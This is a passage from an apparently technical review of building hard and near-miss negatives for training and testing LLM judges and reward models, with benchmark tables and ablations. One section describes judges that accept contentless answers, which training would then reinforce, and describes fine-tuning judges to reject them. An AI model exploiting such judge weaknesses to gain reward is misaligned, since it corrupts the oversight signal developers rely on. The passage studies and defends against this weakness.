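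The researchers built the second set, Hard-Constructed, without using the judges' mistakes. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a minor flaw to the good answer and one or two correct statements to the bad one, while leaving the bad answer's main fault in place. This worked for 139 of about 288 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% on Hard-Empirical and 76.3% on Hard-Constructed, while GPT-4o-mini went from about 27% to 51.1%. The gap between them shrank from about 63 points to 25. The sets differ in other ways too, so selecting on the judges' mistakes may not explain all of this change.

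Claude Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on omissions in Hard-Empirical, 70.5% to 59.2%, but that lead disappeared in Hard-Constructed, where Haiku scored 33.3% and Sonnet 36.7%. Hard-Constructed has only 30 omission questions, so neither judge is clearly better on that set.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also points out that Llama-3.3-70B (56.7%) and GPT-4o-mini (51.7%) did best on omissions, though both were among the three weakest judges overall. Their scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so these two judges may have been insensitive to omissions rather than good at finding them. The stronger judges may have scored below 50% because they noticed the minor flaw in the good answer and missed the omission in the bad one. These pairs resemble the fourth bad judgment about February 2028, in which every statement was true but a step was missing. Adding flaws to the good answer makes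 items harder, but each flaw also makes the answer's label easier to dispute.

The project also tested a simple distractor, padding that doubled the length of the bad answer. On Hard-Empirical, Llama-3.3-70B judged both the plain pair and a more formal rewrite of it correctly 73.9% of the time, but it judged both the plain pair and the padded version correctly only 32.2% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% in both cases. The selection of questions affects all these figures, but it can't easily explain why padding hurt Llama's accuracy so much more than the formal rewrite did.

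### Near-miss records of agents' work

*Aligning Agents via Planning* describes Plan-RewardBench, a test with 1,171 pairs of records of AI agents' work. Each record includes the user's messages, the agent's calls to software tools and the results, and is much longer than an answer to an exam question. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and cases where the available tools are irrelevant or missing.

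About 70% of the records come from agents attempting the tasks normally, so many of the faults are natural mistakes. The researchers made another 22% by altering records, including through the small edits to high-scoring work described earlier. They used rules to produce the remaining 8%, for example by removing a constraint or making the agent repeat a failed call. Three language models rated each record from 1 to 5, and the researchers used the median. Some pairs of records differ by only one point and others by two or more. A separate model then compared the records in each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which it agreed with the ratings.

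The table gives selected results in percent. Guessing would score 50%, and the average covers all seven parts of the test.

| Judge | Hard planning over several turns | Error recovery | Unsafe requests | Irrelevant or missing tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
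| GPT-5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.2 | 68.7 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 67.4 |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of the judges tested. The judges had similar averages but different strengths. GPT-5 did best on unsafe requests but no better than guessing on hard planning, where a model with only 4 billion parameters beat it by 14 points. That result is only suggestive, because the hard planning part has just 73 pairs and each score has a sampling error of about 6 points.

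The labels may also explain some of the low scores. They come from language models, so a judge that correctly disagreed with them would lose points. As a check, two people independently compared 291 pairs. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.71 for planning and 0.86 for unsafe requests. If chance agreement is 50%, the two people agreed on about 86% and 93% of pairs. This is good agreement for such long texts, but the lower planning figure suggests that some planning pairs have no clearly better record.

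In most parts of the test, length does little to distinguish good records from bad ones. In hard multi-turn planning, good records average 6,523 tokens and bad ones 6,554. For unsafe requests, good records average 1,219 tokens and bad ones 2,233, so a judge that prefers shorter records might do better there.

The mistakes suggest that many judges treated activity as a sign of quality. They often preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls to one that answered directly. Some gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, or for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing.

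### Testing consistency without labels

One reason to test judges without labels is that the labels may be wrong. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead checked whether a judge's verdicts were consistent with one another. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so the answers were much closer in quality.

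The first measure is the share of pairs for which swapping the order of the answers changes the verdict. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking, even if the order of the answers never affects its verdicts.

| Judge | Verdict changes with order: easy | Hard | Verdicts to change: easy | Hard |
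|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Even the best judge changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. A judge that picked A or B at random would change its verdict on half of them, and one that always picked the first answer would change it on all of them. The figures for people aren't directly comparable because different people saw the two orders, so their inconsistency includes disagreement between individuals.

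Nearly all of the models' incoherence came from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Each pair with such a change requires at least one correction. On the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed for 25% of 15 pairs, which accounts for 3.75 of its 4.08 corrections. Circular preferences and other contradictions account for the other 0.33 or so.

Some inconsistency may be harmless when two answers are almost equally good, though an ideal judge would then call a tie whichever answer came first. Inconsistency matters more in training. Methods such as GRPO also compare several outputs from a single model, so the hard version is closer to what a judge faces in training. A judge's separate scores can also conflict with its pairwise verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores implied the same verdict as its direct comparison for 68.5% of the easy pairs and 32.5% of the hard ones.

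A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still wrong. One that always chose the longer answer would pass both of these checks, and they would barely detect GPT-4's stable preference for some off-topic answers in LLMBar. Feng and colleagues respond that inconsistent judges also tend to be inaccurate. Across thirteen models, the rank correlation between changed verdicts and errors was 0.80 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.89 on questions from RewardBench 2. Consistency is therefore useful for comparing judges, but it can't replace labels for detecting a shortcut that a judge applies every time.

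Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. When a judge wrote one set of criteria for each question and used it for all 15 pairs, the rate of changed verdicts fell by 16.1%. Debates between copies of a model usually made verdicts less consistent.

Five of the six judges fine-tuned on preference data were more consistent than the models they started from. Skywork-Critic, for example, changed its verdict on 44.0% of the hard pairs, compared with 57.3% for the original Llama model. The exception was JudgeLRM-3B, whose rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. Feng and colleagues blame biases in its training data, which a small model may be more likely to copy.

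## What changes when the off-topic response looks like a good answer?

A judge can easily reject a reply from another conversation because its subject is wrong. A near-miss off-topic response is harder to reject because it is a good answer to a slightly altered instruction. Developers pair this answer with the original instruction as an example of a bad answer. It is well written and its subject is close to the right one, so the judge has to compare it with the exact request. Four projects trained judges of answers on such pairs, and the judges improved a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others.

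### How to make a near-miss

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, give an example that starts from a request for ten things people can do to save energy. They make the pair as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes a related instruction whose correct answer would look like a correct answer to the original without being one. Here it asks for ten ways households can use less water.
2. GPT-4 checks that the two instructions really ask for different things.
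3. A weaker model, GPT-3.5, answers the original instruction, or the researchers take an existing answer from the dataset. This is the good answer, and here it has ten short lines, such as "Turn off lights when not in use".
4. GPT-4 answers the altered instruction. This is the bad answer, with ten tips on saving water and an explanation of each.

The bad answer has the right number of items, gives practical advice and is more detailed than the good one. Its only serious fault is that it is about water. Some of its advice, such as running the dishwasher only when it is full, would also save energy, and both lists recommend shorter showers. A judge therefore has to compare the whole list with the request, because it can't reject the bad answer by finding one irrelevant item.

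*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version of this method. A single prompt asks a model to alter the instruction and then write a good answer to the altered instruction. The same model also answers the original instruction, which probably leaves fewer differences in style between the two answers.

Sometimes the alteration is too small. In one of their training examples, the user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers use the same calculation and get 35%. The judgment the researchers kept for training gives both answers full marks for accuracy, then ranks one higher because it uses the term "percentage difference". The other answer is arguably just as good, so this looks like a mislabelled negative. Training on it teaches the judge to justify a verdict with a trivial difference in wording.

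### What such a pair can teach

The earlier calculation about picture captions can be extended to near-misses. Suppose that for each request, the good answers come from a distribution p and the bad ones, independently, from a distribution q. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the score that minimises the loss is, apart from a constant,

s(request, answer) = log [ p(answer | request) / q(answer | request) ]

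If the bad answers come from random requests, the subject of an answer has a large effect on this ratio. With near-misses, the subject is similar in both distributions and mostly cancels, so the ratio depends mainly on how well the answer fits the exact request.

If one model writes both answers, its answer about saving water is probably about as accurate as its answer about saving energy, so accuracy also does little to distinguish them. Training on the pair can then teach the reward model to check whether an answer addresses the request, but it teaches little about checking facts.

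If a stronger model writes the bad answers, polish doesn't cancel. Suppose 80% of the bad answers and 30% of the good ones explain each item in detail. Training on these pairs alone would then lower the score of a detailed answer, compared with a brief one, by

log(0.8/0.3) + log(0.7/0.2) = 2.2

A judge that learned to prefer less detailed answers would be using a new shortcut, since judges usually prefer more detail. Park and colleagues want some of this effect, because preferred answers in ordinary training data tend to be longer and judges learn to favour length. They warn that their pairs could bias judges against longer answers, and recommend them only as a supplement to other data.

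### Five rounds of training without human labels

Wang and colleagues took 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A model had classified these requests as reasoning tasks. They made a near-miss pair for each request and had a judge write 15 judgments of the pair. They randomly kept one judgment with the right verdict, or dropped the pair if all 15 were wrong.

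They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the judgments they had kept, using supervised fine-tuning. The trained judge wrote the judgments for the next round, but each round of training started from the original Llama model. Only the first round used judgments from a different model, Mixtral.

Training therefore uses the off-topic answers as material for the judge to assess and leaves out the bad judgments. The selection rule is also lenient. A judge that picks the right answer only 20% of the time has about a 96% chance of reaching at least one correct verdict in 15 attempts, and the reasoning behind that verdict may be poor.

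The table gives accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, the overall RewardBench score, and agreement with people on MT-Bench, all in percent.

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 |
| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
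| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 |

The judge's score on Chat Hard rose by 25 points, but its agreement on MT-Bench rose by only 1. After the first round, the judge kept improving on Chat Hard and Safety, but it ended slightly lower on Reasoning and no higher on MT-Bench.

The judge may have learned something general despite its small gain on MT-Bench. People agree with each other on only about 80% of such comparisons, and a version of GPT-4 scored 79.1% on this test, so there was little room to improve. On HelpSteer2, another set of answers rated by people, the judge's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

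Wang and colleagues also trained judges on pairs from other sources, using the same procedure for the judgments. Each judge in the next table had one round of training.

| Source of the requests | What makes the bad answer bad | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| WildChat, reasoning | It answers an altered instruction | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
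| WildChat, coding | It answers an altered instruction | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | The final result is wrong | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Conversations about harmful requests | People preferred the other answer | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 |

Training on coding pairs with altered instructions lowered Chat Hard accuracy by 3 points, so the benefit of such training evidently also depends on the kind of request. Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, which may have more in common with the reasoning requests than with the coding ones.

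Safety improved by at least 10 points with every source, even school mathematics, which is unrelated to harmful requests. Some of the improvement must therefore come from general practice at judging, or from learning to write a judgment in the expected form.

After one round of training on human ratings from HelpSteer2, the judge scored 70.0% on Chat Hard and 86.7% on Reasoning. After four rounds, it scored 77.2% and 85.1%. Training on near-misses instead led to a higher final score on Chat Hard but a lower one on Reasoning. One would expect this if near-misses mainly teach a judge to check whether a response answers the request.

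Near-misses also worked better than simply asking a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. The judge's overall RewardBench score was 83.8% with near-misses and 80.7% with bad answers, both made from the same requests.

### Off-topic answers and wrong answers, separately

OffsetBias combines near-misses with a second kind of bad answer, which Park and colleagues call "erroneous". GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes an answer that seems helpful but has a deliberate fault. The answer may state something false, cover only part of the request, add irrelevant material, omit something necessary or drift from the question. One such answer, about how to open an online store, tells the user to get a physical shop first.

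The researchers discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, which left 3,062 off-topic pairs and 5,442 erroneous ones. They added these 8,504 pairs to about 268,000 examples of human preferences and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the combined data. The new pairs are a small part of the whole, but they make up about one in nine of the examples that compare two answers, because most of the human examples are ratings of single answers.

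Park and colleagues then left out each kind of pair in turn. The next table shows the results on LLMBar, HHH (a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and MT-Bench. The first row is an average calculated from their results for the parts of each test, weighted by size.

| Added to the human preferences | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Off-topic pairs only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
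| Erroneous pairs only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Removing the off-topic pairs from the full set lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 14 points, but on HHH and MT-Bench by less than half a point. Used alone, the off-topic pairs raised accuracy on LLMBar by 8.5 points and hardly changed it on the other two tests. The erroneous pairs alone did not improve accuracy on LLMBar, but they accounted for nearly all the improvement on HHH and MT-Bench.

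Park and colleagues explain the drop on LLMBar by the way its pairs were made. They had adapted their off-topic method from the one behind LLMBar's GPT-4-written altered instructions, so the judge trained on the same kind of trick that the test contains. The results for the separate parts of LLMBar mostly fit this explanation:

| Part of LLMBar | Human preferences only | With all OffsetBias pairs | Change |
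|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions by GPT-4 | 73.4% | 91.8% | +18.4 |
| Neighbouring instructions | 64.2% | 81.0% | +16.8 |
| Pairs made by hand | 57.6% | 71.7% | +14.1 |
| Natural pairs | 81.5% | 86.5% | +5.0 |
| Deliberately unhelpful answers | 59.6% | 60.6% | +1.0 |

The last row fits the explanation less well. GPT-4 wrote deliberately unhelpful answers for both this part of LLMBar and the erroneous pairs, yet the judge barely improved on it. The handmade pairs don't fit well either, because accuracy on them rose by 14 points even though they weren't made the same way as the training pairs. But each of these two parts has fewer than 50 pairs, and each score has a sampling error of about 7 points.

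The researchers also tested their data on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the reward model that made 2 mistakes on Chat and 159 on Chat Hard. They trained a second reward model partly on OffsetBias and averaged its weights with those of the original. The combined model made about 10 mistakes on Chat and 88 on Chat Hard. It scored 90.6% on Reasoning, up from the original's 86.4%.

The few extra mistakes on Chat may come from the new shortcut. In that part of RewardBench, the better answer often comes from a much stronger model, so a reward model that has learned to penalize polished answers would sometimes reject it.

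### A mixture that improves many tests

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges on about 17,000 near-miss pairs, made with the method of Wang and colleagues, and on 5,000 pairs of answers to competition mathematics problems, in which only one answer reaches the correct result.

They trained the judges with GRPO, using five judgments of each pair and rewarding only correct verdicts. For the larger, 70-billion-parameter judge, they removed the KL penalty, so a pair containing a near-miss had no effect on training when all five judgments were correct.

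The table compares this judge with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model it started from. FollowBenchEval contains pairs of answers in which only one meets every condition in the request, such as a word limit. PPE Preference contains votes by users who compared two chatbots' answers.

| Test | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBenchEval, right in both orders | 52.2% | 69.3% | +17.1 |
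| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.7% | +13.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 77.4% | 90.1% | +12.7 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 48.6% | 60.0% | +11.4 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% | +7.2 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 89.6% | 94.9% | +5.3 |
| PPE Preference | 65.9% | 66.3% | +0.4 |

These gains span many tests, but they are less independent than they look. The researchers used RewardBench to decide which version of the judge to keep, which probably raises its score there a little. Two of the tests count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, and J1 was trained on both orders of every pair. A judge can improve on such a test by becoming more consistent without getting much better at recognising the right answer.

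Most of the gain on JudgeBench for the smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, was in consistency. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, but its average accuracy over the two orders rose only from about 55% to 57%. Consistency may also explain part of the larger judge's gain, although that judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness, which uses a single order, rose clearly too.

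The human-preference score barely changed. Again, there may have been little room for improvement, since the far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored only 68.0% on the same test.

### General skill or a familiar test?

These results may mean that near-misses teach a judge to discriminate between answers in general, because they force it to read closely, which helps with any kind of fault. Alternatively, the gains may be largest where researchers built the test the same way as the training data, and the judge may learn less than its best scores suggest.

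The OffsetBias ablation favours the second reading. J1 trained its judges on near-misses and wrong mathematics answers together and didn't test the two sources separately, so its results can't distinguish between the two readings. The near-misses resemble most of Chat Hard, while the mathematics pairs resemble JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, where the bad answer is usually on topic but wrong. A gain on any of these tests could come from the training pairs that resemble that test, the other pairs or practice at judging.

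The evidence is mixed and only suggestive. Within PPE Correctness, the larger judge improved by 12.9 points on mathematics problems and by 4.7 to 6.9 points on the other four kinds of question, which fits the second reading. But its largest gain was on FollowBenchEval, whose pairs come from neither method. That test requires a judge to compare each answer with the exact request, though, so near-misses could plausibly have helped.

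Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced both FollowBenchEval and the training pairs that J1 later reused in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, EvalPlanner, writes a plan for evaluating the answers and then carries it out. They trained separate versions on the two sources, one on 2,500 mathematics pairs and the other on 2,500 near-miss pairs.

| Training pairs | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
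|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics | 98.6% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| Near-misses | 98.3% | 82.9% | 91.7% | 89.3% |

Each kind of training pair helped most on the tests that resemble it. But the mathematics pairs, which contain no off-topic answers, raised Chat Hard by 9.6 points, about three quarters of the 12.7-point gain from near-misses. The remaining 3 points correspond to about 14 of Chat Hard's 456 pairs and could partly be chance. Most of the improvement on Chat Hard therefore didn't require training on off-topic answers.

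This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' result, where training on school mathematics left Chat Hard unchanged. The two studies used different mathematics problems, starting models and training methods. EvalPlanner uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO to contrast judgments that reach the right verdict with ones that don't. With mathematics pairs alone, its overall RewardBench score rose from 84.0% to 86.8% after fine-tuning and to 90.5% after DPO. More than half of the gain came from contrasting the judge's own judgments, a step that Wang and colleagues' method doesn't have. How well a skill carries over to another kind of test may depend as much on the training method as on the bad answers.

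Saha and colleagues also tested a later version of the Self-Taught Evaluator on several benchmarks. The table compares it with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which may not be the exact model it started from. Except on Chat Hard, the figures count a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders.

| Judge | Chat Hard | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.2% | 64.9% | 44.4% | 50.3% |
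| Self-Taught Evaluator | 85.1% | 73.6% | 46.8% | 48.3% |

The Self-Taught Evaluator did much better than the untrained model on RM-Bench, which isn't built from altered instructions. But RM-Bench often pairs a polished bad answer with a plainer good one, so a judge that has learned to look past polish should do well on it. On JudgeBench, where both answers address the question and one is wrong, the Self-Taught Evaluator did no better than the untrained model. This is roughly what the calculation about p and q predicts.

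It also suggests that J1's gain on JudgeBench came mostly from the mathematics pairs or from reinforcement learning. But the starting model also matters. EvalPlanner, trained on both kinds of pair, improved on JudgeBench by 8 points when it started from Llama 3.3 and by less than 1 point from Llama 3.1.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the first reading. Training on near-misses teaches judges to check an answer against the request and to give less weight to polish, which helps on some tests built in other ways. There is little evidence that it teaches them to find factual errors. A large gain on LLMBar or Chat Hard after such training probably overstates how much the judge has improved.

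A more recent study, *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), tests close contrasts on material not made with the same method. The researchers start with answers that already have a yes-or-no label for one criterion, such as whether the answer contains invented facts. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes another answer to the same question that should receive the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two answers in both orders, and the researchers keep the pair only if R1 confirms the intended label each time. This check should remove many mislabelled negatives like the one about percentages.

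They trained Qwen3-8B judges for six criteria and tested them on single answers from the original datasets, excluding the newly written answers. The scores below are averages of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weights both labels equally.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| New pairs only | 75.9 |
| Original labelled answers only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

Adding the pairs improved the average on all six criteria, but on one the gain was within the normal variation between runs. Close contrasts can therefore help on ordinary test answers. The gain was much smaller than those on LLMBar and Chat Hard, and the pairs did little on their own, perhaps because these judges had to score single answers. Zangooei and colleagues didn't compare close contrasts with more distant ones in these results, so some of the 2.5 points may come from having more training examples.

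## How hard should the negatives be?

Harder negatives gave better results than easy ones in most comparisons so far. But dialogue evaluators trained only on hard negatives became worse at rejecting replies from other conversations, so a developer may need some easy ones too. Very hard negatives also cause other problems, including wrong labels. This evidence comes from judges of answers, retrieval, and models that answer questions, so applying it to models that judge other models' judgments is an extrapolation.

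### Negatives that only look easy

Researchers have found that judge models sometimes accept answers with no content. When a judge supplies the reward for training another model, even a low rate of these mistakes matters, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges to reject such answers. Their judges take a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and output yes or no for whether the two answers agree. They started from an existing set of 160,000 examples labelled by a larger model. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution for each question, and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduces the task without beginning to solve it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original set, and fine-tuned two sizes of the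 Qwen2.5 model to produce judges they called Master-RMs.

The table compares these judges with the untrained smaller model and with a judge that other researchers trained on the original 160,000 examples. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance.

| Judge | Contentless answers accepted, average | Highest rate in any single test | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untrained | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
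| 7 billion, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| 7 billion, with 20,000 contentless answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| 32 billion, with 20,000 contentless answers added | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Training on ordinary examples prevented most of the mistakes, and the added examples removed most of those that remained. The smaller judge's agreement with people hardly changed, although 20,000 extra examples labelled "wrong" could have made it reject good answers too. Agreement (kappa) was measured on only 500 answers, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, a difficult public test for this kind of judge, rose from 82.5% to 84.4%.

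The added negatives also helped more in some subjects than in others. On three sets of mathematics problems, the judge trained on ordinary examples already accepted almost no contentless answers, so the added negatives had little to correct. On open-ended reasoning questions, it accepted 5.2% of them, and the added negatives lowered this to 0.7%. Contentless answers were therefore easier for this judge to reject in mathematics than in open-ended reasoning, although a person would find them easy to reject in both.

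In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues also kept some easy negatives: captions of other pictures make up 15% of the final mixture, although they did badly as the only negatives. Other changes to the mixture moved the main benchmark score by at most 1.4 points, so the exact share probably matters little.

### Wrong labels

Choosing negatives because a model fails to reject them also selects for labelling mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 negatives are mislabelled and actually acceptable, and a fairly good model rejects 90% of the truly bad examples but only 10% of the acceptable ones. It fails to reject 95 bad examples and 45 acceptable ones. Keeping only these 140 raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%. In a Bradley-Terry model, the mislabelled pairs also produce some of the largest updates. OffsetBias's filter, which removed pairs that two existing judges both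 got right, carries the same risk.

Retrieval researchers know this problem well. Their datasets usually mark only one or a few documents as relevant to a query, and developers take hard negatives from the other documents that a search program ranks highly. Some of those documents answer the query perfectly well, but nobody has labelled them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use a language model to find them:

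1. For each document, the model copies out a passage that helps to answer the query, or reports that there is none.
2. It ranks the copied passages by how directly and correctly they answer the query.
3. If a negative's passage ranks above the one from the document labelled relevant, the negative becomes a good example.
4. If its passage ranks lower, the researchers drop the document.
5. If the document has no such passage, it remains a negative.

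Suppose the query asks how many days February 2028 has, and the document labelled relevant mentions the 29 days in passing. A document that gives the number outright would be relabelled as a positive example. One that says February has 28 or 29 days would be dropped from the training data, and a history of the calendar that never mentions the length of February would remain as a negative. Choi and colleagues report that relabelling and dropping documents together worked better than either alone on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests.

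The method's caution can exclude useful negatives. The ranking instructions place any passage with a different answer below the one from the relevant document. A document wrongly stating that February 2028 has 28 days would therefore drop out, even though it would make an excellent hard negative. A retriever may not need such examples, since its main job is to find documents on the right subject, but a judge does because it mostly has to tell right answers from wrong ones.

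The third rule for keeping negatives wouldn't carry over to judgments either, because a bad judgment nearly always contains a verdict and some relevant reasoning, so few would count as having no answer. A developer would instead have to check whether each supposedly bad judgment is acceptable. That check would probably remove the fourth judgment about February 2028, which only omits a step. Zangooei and colleagues' check on close contrasts is nearer to what a judge of judges would need, since it keeps a pair only if a second model confirms the label in both orders.

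### Traces of how developers made the negatives

A correctly labelled negative can still teach a model the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer captions written by people over captions written by a model for the same pictures. These negatives look fairly hard, because both captions are about the right picture. The reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In every test where it had to choose among several generated captions, it favoured those with more invented details.

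The good and bad captions in training differed in authorship, length and style as well as in accuracy, and a reward model can use any of these differences. A reward model that had learned nothing would have scored about 50%, so a score far below that suggests a consistent preference that happened to be wrong on the benchmark.

This is why the final method changes a single fact in a human caption, so that the author and style stay the same. The captions can still differ slightly in length. In about two thirds of the pairs they are equally long, but in the rest the bad caption is about 5% shorter. The effect of such a difference is hard to predict, because two reward models of different sizes, trained on the same kind of edits, ended up with opposite length biases.

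Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, tracked the same problem throughout training. They trained retrieval models on two kinds of hard negative. "Mined" negatives were real documents that a search program ranked highly for the query. "Generated" negatives were misleading alternatives written by a strong language model, which was given the query and a relevant document. The table shows results on four datasets, on a scale where 100 means the best documents come first in the top ten.

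| Negatives | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined only | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 |
| Generated only | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Both, with the researchers' corrections | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 |

Training on generated negatives alone almost completely failed, probably because only the good documents were real. A retriever could therefore succeed in training by recognising generated text. That skill is useless in a real search, where all the documents are real. Mixing generated and real negatives helped slightly on one dataset and hurt on the other three.

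At the start of training, the generated negatives were harder than the mined ones. Each had an average softmax share of 0.058, compared with about 0.043 for a mined negative. This share determines how strongly a negative affects training. By the end, the generated negatives had become easy. Their share had fallen more than a thousandfold, to about 0.00004, while the mined negatives' share had fallen only to about 0.009. Since the retriever did not improve much, it had probably found a shortcut.

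Zhang and colleagues argue that such negatives do active harm. They report that the gradients from generated negatives stayed large relative to those from mined ones and increasingly pointed away from the task of judging relevance. But the generated negatives' share collapsed, which should have shrunk their gradients too, so the measure of gradient size may leave the share out. The drop in results on three datasets is stronger evidence of harm.

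The content of the generated negatives was part of the problem. When the researchers grouped documents by similarity, about 24% of the generated negatives fell into groups containing no real documents. These tended to be vague, generic, or off-topic. Better negatives stayed close to the query but got a specific detail wrong, such as a name or a date.

To correct the content, a language model first lists what a document must contain to satisfy the query, then writes a version that violates one of these requirements. An extra term in the loss addresses the shortcut by spreading the generated negatives over the same range of similarity scores as the mined ones, so the score no longer indicates whether a document was generated or mined. With both corrections, the retriever scored 1 to 3 points higher than with mined negatives alone.

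Pairs of judgments can have the same defect when one model writes all the good judgments and another writes all the bad ones, as *FairJudge*'s teacher and weaker judge do. A developer could check for it by training a simple classifier to tell good judgments from bad ones without seeing the question or the answers. The classifier might do a little better than chance even on clean data, because some faults are visible without the question, such as the claim that every even-numbered year is a leap year. If it does nearly as well as the judge of judges, the data probably contain a trace.

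### When the two examples are too close

Editing a good example avoids many traces, but it also makes the two texts more similar, and some training methods handle very similar pairs badly. The clearest evidence comes from models that write answers. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* used a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs of answers, all rated by language models. In about half the pairs, the ratings differed by less than one point. The paper split the pairs into three groups by rating gap, took 5,000 from each, and trained a Llama model on each sample with DPO. The model trained on the widest gaps did best on AlpacaEval 2, and performance fell as the gaps shrank.

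The paper suggests that similar pairs cause "likelihood displacement", where training makes both the good and the bad answer less probable. DPO allows this because its margin depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose the good answer becomes about 7 times less probable and the bad one about 148 times less probable. The logarithms fall by 2 and 5, so the margin is

m = β × (−2 − (−5)) = 3β

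The margin started at 0, so the loss has gone down, but the model is now less likely to write the good answer. This is more likely to happen when the two answers share most of their words, because an update that makes the bad answer less probable also affects the shared words.

The researchers kept the close pairs but trained on them differently. They applied DPO to pairs with a gap of at least half a point, then fine-tuned the model on only the higher-rated answer from each of the remaining 7,387 pairs. This gave better results than DPO alone. It may work partly because supervised fine-tuning only needs the higher-rated answer to be good, and doesn't depend on the other answer being worse, which is often uncertain when the ratings are less than half a point apart.

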